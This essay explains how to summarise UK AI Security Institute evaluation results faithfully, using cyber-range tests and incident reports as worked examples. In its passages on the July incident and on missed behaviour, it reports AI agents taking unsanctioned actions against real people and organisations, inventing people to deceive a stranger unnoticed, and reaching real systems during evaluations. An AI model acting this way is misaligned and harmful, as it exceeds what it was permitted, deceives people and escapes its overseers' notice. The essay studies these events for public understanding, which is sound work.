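A newspaper can't print all seven conditions, but it could write that in British government tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually solved small hacking exercises that take an expert about 15 minutes. "Usually" replaces the 80% success rate, and "small hacking exercises" helps keep readers from imagining an attack on a bank. The token limit can go in a note unless the article is about what the model can't do.

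### Writing a faithful summary

Someone summarising a result can start by answering six questions:

- **What did the institute test?** Describe the task in ordinary words, and name the model and version. "Took over a simulated company network" tells a stranger more than "solved Zero Energy".
- **Under which settings?** Mention any that the public wouldn't have, such as disabled safeguards, and any help the agent got at the start.
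- **Compared with whom?** A score means more beside an older model's score or an expert's time.
- **How uncertain is the result?** Give counts, since "3 of 10" warns readers about a small sample and "30%" doesn't.
- **What does it not show?** Choose the wrong conclusion that this reader is most likely to draw.
- **What decision does it bear on?** A minister and a network manager may need different summaries of the same test.

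Readers need to know how often a behavior occurred, even when the headline is true. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) correctly reported that all five models had cheated. But AISI had found only that each did so at least some of the time, and readers can't tell from the headline whether that means one run in a hundred or nearly every run.

The Zero Energy range, which AISI reported on in December 2026, is a good test of the method because the first headlines varied so much. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) told Polish readers that ChatGPT had broken British security in five hours, the time of the fastest run, as if it had attacked the country's real defences. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, made clear in the headline that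 it was a test, but not that nobody was defending the network. A better headline would be:

> AI model takes over simulated company network with no human defenders

A two-sentence briefing could add the settings, the main limit and the decision:

> OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a fairly well-secured simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help and with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. No security staff were defending the network, so the test doesn't show that the model would succeed against a company that watches its network closely. Organisations that don't watch their networks closely should review their defences now.

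The technical note can then give a specialist enough to check the briefing, including the test dates and fastest run that Constantin reports:

> AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released the model. The agent started with a network connection but no account, and the designers had not planted a route for it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (95% interval for this network: 76–100%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had automated protection but no active defenders. AISI had disabled some Windows security features, and a configuration mistake let agents bypass the outer machines.

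For a propensity result, such as the July incident, the summary has to say how often the behaviour occurred and what the agents were supposed to be doing. The headline could be:

> AI agents targeted real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a UK hacking test

The briefing could be:

> In July 2026, AI agents with internet access and no hacking filters took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a British hacking test. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm and can't say how often agents would do this elsewhere, but anyone who gives a capable agent internet access should restrict and monitor it.

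And the technical note:

> Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, most of them part of one sustained effort. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (95% interval: 11–35%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and five other models in 0 of 44. The true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows because some agents reused what others had left behind. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that the rules allowed no solution. Follow-up tests published in October suggest that Mythos 5 wasn't simply mistaking real targets for simulated ones.

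AISI couldn't have written that last sentence in August. The explanation for a behaviour may change after the count is settled, so a note on a propensity result needs a date and sometimes a revision.

### From a test to real-world risk

A cyber range result shows a minister what a model can do to one network. The risk to the country also depends on who can get the model, whether its safeguards hold, what attackers want and how well their targets defend themselves.

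Real attacks may require much less skill than the test. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The rise therefore shows that organisations that have neglected basic security could be at risk even from models that score poorly on a hard range, but it doesn't confirm that criminals can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

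Incidents in other tests support this. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases the models used basic methods, such as passwords or keys left exposed.

### From a trend to a forecast

AISI warns that its doubling times are not predictions, and its eight-month estimate soon proved too slow. In mid-2025, models succeeded half the time on cyber tasks a little over an hour long. Doubling every eight months, that length would have reached about two and a half hours by spring 2026. By then, Claude Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite on every attempt, including one of 12 hours.

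A doubling time can inform a forecast, but a forecast also needs evidence that test scores can't provide. AISI wrote that its results didn't show when AI would reach any particular threshold or how it would perform against defended systems. The NCSC makes such judgements separately. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects the threat to 2028, and its 2026 report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but "unlikely" to change their goals fundamentally. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" conventionally means a chance of roughly 80% to 90%. Ministers can plan around such a judgement and later check whether it was right.

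### From "not observed" to "absent"

In December 2025 the *Frontier AI Trends Report* said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate or underperform spontaneously. The press release said more broadly, "No models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". A reader could easily take that to mean that models don't behave this way. Seven months later, agents in an AISI test invented people to deceive a stranger, and nobody noticed for up to three days. AISI then began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, so the press release may turn out to be wrong even about the earlier tests.

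The same problem arises with attacks outside the laboratory. On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws. Martin again reported no corresponding rise in exploitation on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC disclosed the marked rise since September. These statements aren't about exactly the same thing, but they suggest that an increase can be under way for weeks before officials can see it. Victims first have to notice and report an attack, and investigators have to find signs that AI was involved.

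A statement that something has not been observed should include who looked, how they looked and how many chances they had to see it. For example, "We read 2,700 transcripts and found no stated intention to underperform" is more useful to a policymaker than "There is no evidence of underperformance", which could be true even if nobody had looked.

### How governments have used the results

The UK government describes its use of AISI's findings mostly in general terms. Its factsheet says the findings inform policy decisions, strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it does not name any decision that a particular result changed.

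The clearest public link is to cybersecurity guidance. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, and its summary states that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz's headline included both the result and the NCSC's call to revisit risk assessments, so readers learned what to do as well as what had happened. After the July incident, AISI had urged organisations to make cybersecurity a board-level responsibility, sign up for the NCSC's free warning service and require basic security certification from their suppliers. These measures make sense even if AISI's estimates are fairly inaccurate.

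Ministers have also grown more alarmed in public. In December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as proof that Britain took responsible development seriously. By October 2026 he was warning that British cyber defences were "likely" to be breached and wanted more done about unauthorised activity by agents (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*).

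No published document appears to connect a CAISI result to an American decision to release or hold back a model, and the White House has withheld the framework that would explain how officials use such results. In the nearest public example, the American company OpenAI used its own rules to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November, and Britain's AISI wrote that its Zero Energy results supported that rating. AISI had run its tests shortly before the launch, but the timing doesn't show that they affected the rating or the release.

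### Burying a warning or overstating it

People who worry that caveats obscure warnings can cite the December 2025 press release. Most of it was accurate, but it put improved safeguards near the top and autonomy near the end, and it gave no figure for autonomy. An official who read it would have had little reason to prepare for what happened the following summer. AISI's incident report was better because it described the attack on the open-source project before listing the reasons for caution. It then explained that the warning still held because the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

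The opposite worry, that alarming summaries damage an institute's credibility, also has some basis. Pinsent Masons reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own incidents that summer, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI has no product to sell, but it tests the same models and often reports similar events, so people could come to distrust its warnings too. An institute that describes every new record as an emergency will also find it harder to get attention for a real one.

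Institutes sometimes supply alarming phrases themselves. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, posted that the models "blew through" the new tests, and Constantin put those words in a headline beside the fastest time. De Zoete's next sentence, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," was more informative because it showed that the institute had underestimated the pace of progress. AISI could make such statements more convincing by publishing its expectations before each test. Readers could then see how often models did better or worse than it had expected.

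The best way to avoid both problems is to state the warning and its most important limit in the same sentence, as in "took over a simulated company network with no human defenders". Conditions that wouldn't change what the reader does can go in the technical note. An institute should also correct coverage that understates a finding as readily as coverage that inflates it, since "misbehaving in the lab" needed a correction at least as much as "hacking spree" did.
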